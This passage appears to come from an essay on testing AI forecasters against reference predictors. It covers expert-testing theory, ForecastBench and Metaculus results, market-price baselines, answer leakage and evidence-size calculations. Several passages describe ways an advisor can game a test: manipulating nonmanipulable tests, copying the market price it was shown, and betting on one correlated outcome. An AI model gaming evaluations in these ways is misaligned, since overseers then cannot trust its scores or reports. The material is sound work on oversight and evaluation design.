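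With an endless record, they construct a test that works. The overseer can learn the coin's exact bias from the outcomes and the weights the advisor initially gave to different biases from its forecasts, then apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's nonmanipulable test to both.

An overseer can't wait for an endless record, but a real advisor will often be unsure and want to learn from the outcomes. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) therefore have the advisor name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. For example, an advisor that can't yet tell whether a coin's bias is 0.3 or 0.7 could commit to answering after 100 tosses, and the overseer could test the answer on later tosses. They proved that if the overseer accepts only theories that experts can learn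 and use for prediction in this way, an advisor that knows the process passes the test and an uninformed one can't manipulate it.

### Using the overseer's own beliefs

An overseer who doesn't want to exclude any law completely may still consider some laws more likely than others. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, uses the overseer's own beliefs as the prior. The reference is what the overseer would forecast without the advisor, updated after each outcome. The advisor may know these beliefs in full. It passes if its forecasts meet two conditions over an endless record:

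- The likelihood ratio eventually stays above 1 by some fixed amount.
- The squared differences between the advisor's forecasts and the reference's add up to infinity.

Without the second condition, an ignorant advisor could disagree with the reference until it got ahead, then keep its lead by copying the reference forever. For example, against a reference of 50%, it could say 60% on the first day. Half the time, this would give it a lead of 1.2 to 1.

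If the overseer's beliefs are right on average, an uninformed advisor has no chance of passing. Outcomes drawn according to those beliefs follow the reference, so the likelihood ratio of an advisor that keeps disagreeing with the reference shrinks towards zero. An advisor that stops disagreeing fails the second condition. The argument resembles the one behind Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison of two experts.

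An informed advisor passes unless the overseer's own forecasts approach the true probabilities quickly. In the coin example, the overseer's typical error after t tosses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. Stewart shows that this is just slow enough for the squared errors to add up to infinity, so the informed advisor passes. But if the overseer starts out sure that the bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, a few dozen tosses will usually show which, and even an informed advisor will fail.

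Stewart argues that such a false rejection does little harm, because the overseer would soon have made nearly the same forecasts anyway. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* similarly distinguishes knowing the true law from being valuable to the person who hires the expert. Stewart also questions the usual requirement that an informed advisor pass under every possible law. Rejecting one particular law out of hand would matter only to an overseer who gave that exact law positive probability. An overseer who refuses to reject any law this way must be extremely averse to uncertainty.

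An overseer with wrong beliefs could still reject valuable advisors. But Stewart points out that, whatever the overseer believes, the laws under which an informed advisor might fail form a category one set, though such laws need not be rare in practice.

Stewart's test also needs an endless record to reach a verdict, but Pomatto connects it to tests that finish. If the overseer is certain not to learn the truth quickly, the laws under which informed advisors pass form a paradigm that meets Pomatto's condition, with the overseer's beliefs as the prior. The overseer can therefore find a deadline for each of these laws.

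### When being fooled does no harm

An overseer may care more about avoiding bad decisions than about identifying ignorance. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya consider a decision maker who starts with a theory and must decide whether to adopt a new one. Their test passes every true theory, and it passes a false theory only if acting on it instead of the initial theory would not cause substantial harm.

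Intuitively, if the initial theory is correct, a false theory that keeps making different forecasts will fall further and further behind it in likelihood until it fails. A false theory that passes must eventually make nearly the same forecasts as the initial theory, so decisions based on it will be nearly as good.

The guarantee has two important limitations. According to Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Echenique and Shmaya calculate the expected harm using the initial theory, and their result is for a decision maker who becomes extremely patient. If the initial theory is badly wrong, decisions that look harmless under it may be disastrous. Extreme patience also makes any early loss negligible in the long-run average, which is reasonable for a shop that orders too many umbrellas one week but not for a town that a dam failure could destroy.

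Echenique and Shmaya also found that when many overseers with different initial theories each apply the test, some versions lead them collectively to reject most theories, true or false. Other versions accept true theories and reject false ones.

Olszewski and Peski protect the decision maker without relying on an initial theory. Under their contract, the decision maker gives the expert a trial period, then dismisses the expert if the average payoff, after paying the expert, falls below what default actions would have earned. An expert who stays receives a small share of the benefit. If the decision maker is infinitely patient, they get nearly the full benefit of an informed expert's advice, and an uninformed expert can reduce their long-run average payoff only slightly, whatever happens.

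This contract requires the decision maker to know what the default action would have earned. Babichenko shows that the problem is much harder when people see only the results of the option they chose. In his model of a government and an opposition, each side cares only about winning the test. With two options, no test that averages a score for each decision can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would achieve. Choosing at random would already achieve half. An overseer who lets an AI make decisions and judges it on their results could therefore identify a knowledgeable system while encouraging it to choose badly.

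### When the paradigm is wrong

A paradigm that leaves out the true law can make the overseer reject an advisor for knowing something the overseer doesn't. Suppose an economic forecaster answers 100 questions about events that all depend on whether a recession begins, which has a 50% chance. Each event has a 70% chance if a recession begins and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The overseer wrongly assumes that the questions are independent, asks for all the probabilities in advance, and uses the coin reference, which updates after each outcome.

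Before anyone knows about the recession, the correct forecast for every question is 50%. If 70 events happen, the reference adjusts to the pattern early, while the advisor stays at 50% and finishes more than 400 to 1 behind. The advisor will fail the test about 98% of the time, even though it knew exactly how the questions were related.

Pomatto recognises this risk and describes paradigms that exclude as few laws as possible. The overseer picks a reference and accepts every law at a distance of more than 1 − ε from it. Adding any other law would make the paradigm untestable. The overseer thus rules out an advisor's law only for being too close to the reference, not for failing to fit a particular theory of how the world works.

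This answers the objection fairly well when there are many outcomes, because a law that stays close to the reference over a long record can't offer a large, lasting advantage. It is a poor answer when there are few outcomes, since a law can then be close to the reference and still be useful. Over ten questions, a law that gives each event a 60% chance is only a distance of 0.26 from a reference that always gives 50%. The overseer would have to exclude this law, although the advisor's extra ten percentage points might be valuable on every question.

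The overseer can reduce the risk by checking the paradigm against past outcomes before testing anyone. In the recession example, previous sets of questions would have shown that the events tended to happen together. If an advisor's law falls outside the paradigm, that is evidence that the advisor and the overseer disagree, and the overseer needs another way to decide which of them is wrong.

### What to assume about one-off questions

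People often ask an AI about events that have no obvious common pattern, such as an election, a court ruling and the failure of a dam. No paradigm is testable on a single yes-or-no question. The distance between two forecasts is the difference between their probabilities, and an average can't be more than 0.5 away from both the lowest and the highest forecast in the paradigm. So if an informed advisor passes 95% of the time, an ignorant one can guarantee itself about a 45% chance of passing.

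With many questions, the overseer could assume that the events are independent but let each have a different probability. The overseer can test this assumption with the coin reference. If the events are independent, the share that happen in a long record must track the average of their true probabilities. The coin reference gives zero probability to that share tracking any one series of averages fixed in advance.

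But an advisor can pass this test with very little knowledge. If 30% of the events happen, an advisor that gives every event a 30% chance will usually pass, even if it can't tell an unlikely event from a likely one. Pomatto's definition requires only that each ignorant strategy fail under some law in the paradigm. Here, the overseer can find such a law by changing the overall frequency, so the test mainly detects ignorance of that frequency. To test for knowledge of individual questions, the overseer needs a reference that already uses that frequency.

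A stronger assumption allows a much faster test. Suppose the overseer chooses independent questions that an informed advisor could answer with 90% confidence, such as whether an inspection will find a blocked drain, and accepts only forecasts of 10% or 90%. The reference always gives 50%. On 20 questions, the advisor passes if at least 15 outcomes match the side it favoured. An informed advisor passes 99% of the time. If the rainmaker chooses between 10% and 90% by tossing a fair coin for each question, an ignorant advisor passes only 2% of the time, so no strategy can guarantee an ignorant advisor a higher pass rate.

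This paradigm suits questions whose answers depend on evidence that the advisor might have and the overseer lacks. It would be a poor choice for estimating a dam's chance of failure next year, because even the best-informed engineer might be unable to give a more informative answer than 1 in 500. Olszewski and Sandroni proposed a related test that rejects experts who too often give forecasts close to 50%. Stewart objects that such forecasts can be very informative. For example, if the overseer believes an event has a 5% chance, a well-founded forecast of 50% could change the decision.

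When only one outcome will be available, offering a payment may work better for the overseer than setting a test. The wager that Barreras and Riascos proposed needs a rival expert, but *At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) describes incentives that work without one. They lead informed experts to report honestly and uninformed experts to repeat the overseer's original view, even if the overseer doesn't know the experts' attitudes to risk.

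A payment based on the Brier score illustrates the idea for a risk-neutral expert. Suppose the overseer's own forecast is 30%, and the expert receives $1 for every 0.01 by which its score beats the overseer's and pays $1 for every 0.01 by which it is worse. An expert who knows that the true probability is 50% expects to earn $4 by saying so. An uninformed expert who says 50% will lose $4 on average if the overseer is right, but can avoid any loss by repeating 30%. An uninformed expert who judges each choice by its worst case will therefore repeat the overseer's forecast. A model trained to maximise its average reward would instead report whatever probability it believed, even if it had no good reason for that belief.

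## Choosing a reference for real AI forecasters

The references in the previous section were formulas. People who test AI forecasters usually compare them with predictors that already exist, such as a market price or a panel of skilled forecasters. If the advisor wins, what we can conclude depends on which predictor it beat.

| Reference | What an advisor shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Base rate (how often similar events happen) | It can tell likelier events from less likely ones |
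| "No change from today" | It can see some changes coming |
| Older or smaller AI model | It is better than that model, which may itself be poor |
| The same model without search tools | The information it looks up is useful |
| Median forecast of a crowd | It is more accurate than that crowd's pooled opinion |
| Superforecasters | It is more accurate than skilled people working under the conditions of the test |
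| Market price | It has information that traders have not put into the price, or it corrects a bias in the price |

### Simple references

A base rate is the easiest reference to set up. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about current affairs and to look up the answers several months later. About 29% of the answers were yes. The long-run figure on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is about 30%, so an overseer could have picked 30% as the reference before seeing any answers, and it would have scored 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, which gives them skill scores of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.13. All three could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but many people who follow the news can do that too. An overseer can make the test harder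 by using narrower base rates, such as one for court rulings and another for space launches, though each will then be based on fewer past cases.

A "no change" reference predicts that things will stay as they are. Metaculus uses the same idea when it asks its own AI forecasters for the outcome if nothing changed and advises them to put extra weight on it. The reference should still give change some probability. If "no change" had meant "no" on all of Bosse and colleagues' questions, forecasting 0% every time would have scored 0.29, worse than forecasting the base rate. A better version sets the probability of no change to how often the status quo held on earlier questions spanning the same length of time, because a situation is more likely to last a week than a year.

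An older or smaller model is a convenient reference because it can answer any question the advisor can, on the same day and from the same evidence. To give models the same evidence, Bosse and colleagues separated research from forecasting. An AI agent searched the web and saved what it found, and the models then gave probabilities based on the saved material. Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025 but could still forecast from research that GPT-5 had done in October. When the evidence is shared, a difference in score reflects the models' judgement, unless the newer model learned some of the answers in training.

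Beating an old model is weak evidence of skill. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a specialised system that beats a year-old general model may be no better than a current general one. Small improvements are also hard to detect. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 AI forecasters with the same instructions on about 300 questions. GPT-5.1 came first and o3, an OpenAI model about seven months older, came fourth, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

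Comparing a model with a copy that can't search tests the value of the search. In *AIA Forecaster*, letting the model choose its own searches improved its Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114 on one set of past questions. The difference was far larger on 64 live questions in August 2025, where the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. An advisor could therefore beat the version without search and still do worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

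The strength of a crowd as a reference depends on who is in it and how the overseer combines their answers. A 2024 survey of the public collected about 49 answers per question. According to *AIA Forecaster*, the median answer scored 0.145 and the mean answer 0.159 (lower is better), so the median was the stronger reference even though both came from the same people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI models had passed the public's median by October 2025, when the best models still trailed superforecasters, with a score of 0.101 compared with 0.081.

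### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

The survey was part of ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with a continual supply of new questions. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from templates applied to data series, such as share prices or records of armed conflict. The other half, which ForecastBench calls market questions, come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

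In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The p-value for the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate was 0.41, and those for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values mean that the tests didn't detect a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the accuracies are equal. The institute interprets the results as parity rather than a win for AI.

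The human data in this comparison are old and limited. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from their answers becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the test conditions it describes are still relevant. An AI system that matches this reference is about as accurate as skilled people filling in a survey, which is a lower standard than matching a team that follows a question for months. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

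The AI systems also answered different questions from the humans, so ForecastBench compares them indirectly, using the market price as the common reference for market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from the public data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's system led the market by 0.022 on its own, later questions. The 95% intervals for these leads run from 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and from 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi, so they overlap almost entirely.

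The bridge works only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on which questions it gets. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best against the market when the price is close to 50%. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' lead by only 0.0006.

*AIA Forecaster* compared its system with superforecasters directly, by giving it the questions they had answered. The system runs several AI agents that search the news separately, and a supervising agent then investigates their disagreements. On 498 questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. The drawback is that many of the answers were public by the time the system ran, so the result depends on whether those answers were kept from it.

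The small lead also depended on a final correction that moves forecasts away from 50%, turning 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. Before the correction, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. A fair comparison should therefore correct the humans' forecasts too. When the researchers did this, using the strength that in hindsight gave the superforecasters their best score, the AI system still scored better.

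### Professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a more recent comparison. Each season, developers enter AI forecasters, or bots, and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026 there were 99 shared questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, it then compared the bot team's median forecast with the professionals' median forecast.

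*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

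On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer result, published in December 2026, is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

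The averages were close, but in spring the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions. Many of the bots' wins were larger, however. The bots also did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions, although the samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

The bot team's strength depended on which bots were selected. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, so the median of every available AI model would have been a much easier reference to beat than the median of the best ten.

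AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places, though de Neufville works with one of the competing companies. The news agency AFP reported that AI agents finished first and second in September. But a contest winner is a less reliable guide than a team chosen in advance, because luck partly determines who wins.

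Luck affects forecasters' rankings more when the questions are related. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a set of questions asked in 2024 about politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster that assumes one winner has about an even chance of an outstanding score on the whole set, and so a better chance of coming first than an honest forecaster that averages over the two possible winners. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

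### Market prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance of the event. The price is a hard reference to beat because anyone with a better forecast can profit by trading, which moves the price towards that forecast. It is easier to beat when few people trade.

*AIA Forecaster* compares its system with market prices on two sets of questions. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, where lower is better. On 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each, the system did worse than the price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111.

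The researchers then looked for the weighted average of the two forecasts with the lowest Brier score. On the heavily traded markets, the best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67. If the price was 60% and the system's forecast was 90%, the combined forecast would be about 70%. On questions not used to set the weights, the mixture scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, which is evidence that the system had information the price didn't reflect. This evidence is weaker than 1,610 independent forecasts would provide, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

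On the ForecastBench questions, mixing in the price made the system's forecasts slightly worse. This is unsurprising because the system already had the price as an input. Without it, the system scored 0.085, still better than the price alone.

Some AI developers point to trading profits instead of scores. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder says his system turned $35 into $2 million on the Kalshi market in seven months. Profits like this would be hard to explain without some advantage over the market, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Foresight Arena* that profit also depends on the timing and size of bets, as well as forecasting skill. They cite an experiment in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost 16% to 31% on Kalshi but only about 1% on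 average on Polymarket.

### When the advisor copies the price

An advisor that can see the market price can match the market by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices.

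A close match doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree. A better check is to run the same model with and without the price. ForecastBench does this with its own models and reports the results on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus calculated that the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models looked competent when they had the price, but their changes to it lowered the score. On the main leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the unchanged price.

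Superforecasters also had the prices, and mentioned them in some of their written explanations. An overseer can let the advisor see the reference, but should then judge the advisor on what it adds to the reference.

Foresight Arena scores an advisor against the market price by subtracting the advisor's Brier score from the market's. If the price is 60%, the advisor says 80% and the event happens, the advisor scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, it scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. An advisor that copies the price always scores zero, so it gets no credit for the market's accuracy.

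The design also stops advisors from copying each other. Before the deadline, each one submits a coded version of its forecasts that it can't change, and it reveals the forecasts only after the deadline. The market price at the deadline is the reference, so no advisor can gain by using a later price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's published rankings come from a simulation, so they illustrate the scoring method but don't measure how good any real model is.

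Small differences in the date of a reference price can matter. ForecastBench shows its participants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. On 3,175 questions, Dominus found that this price scored 0.084, while the price on the due date scored a better 0.077. An advisor that looked up the current price could therefore beat a reference based on the older one without any judgement of its own.

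The same gap can also count against an advisor. Dominus tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. He says he compared the entries with the price they were shown, but his calculation uses the price on the due date. An entry that copied the price it was shown would have scored 0.008 worse than the market for that reason alone. The comparison of 204 entries with the unchanged price is fairer because it corrects for the ten days.

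### When past questions leak their answers

Waiting for new questions to resolve takes months, so researchers often test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved. They try to restrict the model to what people knew at an earlier date, then ask it about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways the answers can leak.

The first is training. Developers publish a training cutoff date for each model, but they intend it as a guide for users, not a guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When researchers told it that its cutoff was in November, it gave the correct day and place. This might have been a guess, because the press had discussed the visit in October. A model's release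 date is a much safer limit on what its training data could include.

Search engines are the second source. A web page can keep its original date after someone adds new material. Even if every date is right, a modern search engine ranks old pages by what later proved important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

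The third is the question itself. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already knows the answer in 2025, it must be no.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a check for leaks in its own searches. Human reviewers examined 502 search records and found 25 leaks, 16 of which an automated checker had caught. The estimated leak rate across all search results was about 1.65%. At that rate, a forecaster that read 20 independent results for a question would have a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak.

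The leaks still seem to have made little difference. When the researchers replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, its score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. However, the checker missed about a third of the known leaks and wasn't designed to detect biased rankings. The 64 live questions are cleaner evidence, because nobody knew their answers when the system made its forecasts. The system scored 0.100 on them and the market 0.111, a difference too small to be significant in a sample of that size.

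### When the test selects the wrong questions

A test that keeps only the questions with known answers can distort the comparison. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within ten years, and 20 of the events will happen, at a steady rate of two a year. After one year, two questions have resolved yes and none has resolved no. On those two questions, an advisor that always predicts 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a reference that correctly predicts 20% gets 0.64.

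Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another set were trivial for a similar reason. The remedy is to keep a question only if either answer would be known by the time of scoring.

Writing questions from news reports after the fact creates another bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One such set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

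The mix of questions can also determine which forecaster gets the better average score. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events with a 5% chance each, using the Brier score, where lower is better. One forecasts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the toss-ups, for an average of 0.125. The other says 5% for every rare event but lowers its score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. An overseer worried about dam failures would want the first forecaster, even though the second has the better average. Reporting scores on rare events separately avoids this problem.

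Errors in the recorded answers penalise confident forecasters. A human expert who checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' automatically resolved questions found four mistakes. If 5% of recorded answers are wrong, events that are certain to happen will be recorded as a yes only 95% of the time. A forecaster who says 95% for these events will get a better score on average than one who correctly says 100%.

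Results on quick, ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions an overseer cares about. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Human forecasters can also be a poor reference on particular subjects. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one by November. Beating people on questions about AI progress is therefore less impressive than beating them on elections.

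### A procedure for the comparison

An overseer can avoid most of these problems by settling the rules before anyone makes a forecast:

1. Fix the reference before drawing the questions. It should normally be whatever the overseer would rely on without the advisor. The overseer should also settle how to combine a panel's answers and which score to use. Otherwise someone can try seven references afterwards and report the one that the advisor beat.
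2. Draw the questions by a rule that ignores their answers, and keep only those for which both a yes and a no would be known by the scoring date. The subjects and time spans should resemble those of the overseer's real decisions.
3. Record both forecasts at the same moment and seal the advisor's until the deadline. If the advisor can see the reference, the overseer should also run it without the reference to find out how much it depends on it. For past questions, the model's release date should come before the first outcome.
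4. Add a recalibrated copy of the reference as a second hurdle, using only earlier questions to make the correction.
5. Combine the advisor with the reference, again setting the weights on earlier questions, and report how much the combination improves on the recalibrated reference alone.

The last comparison needs the recalibrated reference because an advisor could copy the market price and push it away from 50%. If market prices were too close to 50%, mixing the advisor's forecasts with them would improve the score even though the advisor had added no information about any event.

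On the heavily traded markets in *AIA Forecaster*, the AI system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two with a third of the weight on the AI system had about 4% less error than the price alone.

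## Rare and delayed outcomes: how much evidence a comparison needs

The AI comparisons in the previous section used dozens or hundreds of questions that resolved within months. An overseer who cares about rare or distant events will see far fewer informative outcomes, but can calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

Each outcome changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the advisor says q and the reference says r, the change is ln(q/r) when the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) when it doesn't. If the advisor's forecast is the true probability p, its average gain per question is

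D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Pomatto used for whole records, applied to a single question. It is zero if the two forecasts agree and grows as they move apart. Reaching a likelihood ratio of L takes a total gain of ln L, so the advisor needs about (ln L)/D independent questions. The table uses L = 20, for which ln L is about 3.00. If the reference is right, an advisor has at most a 5% chance of reaching that ratio.

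| Reference says | Advisor rightly says | Average gain per question | Questions needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.193 | 16 | 12 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0201 | 149 | 89 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0132 | 228 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00674 | 445 | 0.4 |
| 0.048% | 0.2% | 0.00134 | 2,243 | 4.5 |

The last row is for the dam from the opening example, with the historical failure rate as the reference. An overseer would need more than 2,000 years of records from one such dam, or about six years of records from 360 of them if their failures were independent.

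An advisor that is only roughly right needs more questions, because its own divergence from the true probability reduces its average gain. If the reference gives 1% and the truth is 3%, an advisor that gives 5% needs about 360 questions, compared with 228 for one that gives 3%. An advisor that gives 7% will fall behind the reference, even though it correctly puts the probability above 1%.

### Two rare events

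Suppose the reference predictor assigns each event a 1% probability and the advisor correctly assigns 3%. Each event multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The log of the ratio grows by an average of 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132 per question, so the comparison needs about 230 questions, including about seven events, to reach a ratio of 20.

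With so few events, the ratio depends heavily on chance. After 230 questions, it is 23 if seven events have happened but only 7.5 if six have. The advisor has slightly more than an even chance of having reached a ratio of 20 by then, and it needs about 750 questions for a 90% chance.

The number of events needed hardly depends on how rare they are. If the reference assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the advisor correctly assigns 3 in 10,000, the comparison needs about 23,000 questions, but still only about seven events. An overseer planning a test of warnings should therefore ask how long it will take to see seven events.

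The result differs when the advisor gives the lower risk. Suppose the reference predictor gives 1% and the advisor correctly gives 0.1%. Each non-event multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each event divides it by ten. The average gain in the ratio's natural logarithm is 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674 per question, so the comparison needs about 445 questions.

That average combines two very different cases. The advisor has a 72% chance of answering 332 questions without an event, which is enough to reach a ratio of 20. If an event occurs before then, it cancels the gain from about 254 non-events, and the advisor will need at least 587 questions in total.

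A record with no events also can't show how low the advisor's probability should have been. After 332 non-events, an advisor that had assigned the event zero probability would have a ratio of 28, higher than the correct advisor's 20. Only an event would reveal the error, by reducing that advisor's ratio to zero.

### Questions that share a cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that 20 questions all depend on one court ruling and so have the same answer. The reference assigns yes a probability of 50% on each question, and the advisor assigns 60%. If the overseer collects every forecast in advance and multiplies the ratios, the advisor scores 1.2²⁰, or about 38, if the answer is yes. An advisor that knows nothing about the court then has a 50% chance of passing, although the test should pass such an advisor at most 5% of the time.

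The overseer can prevent this by asking the questions one at a time and showing both forecasters each answer before the next question. After the first answer, a competent reference will move close to 0% or 100% on the other 19, so the advisor will have little to gain. If the forecasters have to forecast everything at once, the overseer can ask for the probability of each combination of answers, or count the whole group as one question.

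More often, questions are only partly related. Suppose they come in groups of m, and the differences between the two forecasters' scores have a correlation of ρ within each group. The variance of a group's total is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions, so n questions give a comparison about as precise as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 230 questions in groups of ten, a correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective number of 121, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 42.

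Long forecasting periods create the same problem. If an advisor gives a dam's chance of failure within the next 12 months and updates it every month, ten years produce about 120 forecasts but only ten separate years. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe a standard correction. The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error. For forecasts made k periods ahead, the overseer calculates that error from

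γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁),

where γ₀ is the variance of the score differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart. Leaving out the covariances would usually make the advisor's lead look more certain than it is.

### Betting against the reference

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2020) treats a probability forecast as an offer to sell bets. If the reference gives an event a 1% chance, a ticket paying $1 if the event happens costs 1 cent, and a ticket paying $1 otherwise costs 99 cents. A sceptic starts with $1 and tries to make money at these prices, never risking more than they have. The factor by which the sceptic multiplies the money measures the evidence against the reference. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

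An overseer can use the advisor's forecasts to place the bets. If the advisor says 3%, the overseer puts 3 cents of each dollar on the event and 97 cents against it. The 3 cents buy three tickets, worth $3 if the event happens. The 97 cents buy 0.98 of a ticket, worth 98 cents if it doesn't. Either way, the money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Shafer proves that every bet of this kind, where the bettor can lose no more than the stake, is a likelihood ratio between some alternative forecast and the reference.

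If the advisor is right, putting the whole dollar on the event has a higher expected payoff, $3 instead of about $1.04, but also a 97% chance of leaving nothing to bet with. Because successive bets multiply, Shafer recommends maximising the average logarithm of the money, a rule that John Kelly proposed for gamblers in 1956. Splitting the money according to the advisor's probabilities maximises this average, and the average logarithmic gain is D. Over n questions, this gives e^(nD), which Shafer calls an *implied target*. With 100 questions in the 1% and 3% case, the target is only 3.7, so the overseer can see before starting that 100 questions are too few.

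The overseer can check the money after every question and stop at any time. If the reference is right, every bet is fair, and no rule for stopping can raise the average final amount above the original $1. That includes the rule of stopping at $20, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. By contrast, someone who repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every outcome and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if the two forecasters are equally good.

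The same reasoning limits false rejections. If the advisor is right, the chance that its money ever falls to 5 cents is also at most 1 in 20, so an overseer can stop the test and reject the advisor at that point.

Being able to stop early is useful when nobody knows when the next event will come. In the 1% and 3% case, an overseer who stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20 will need an average of between 228 and 311 questions. The average is a range because the last event can take the ratio past 20, to anything below 60.

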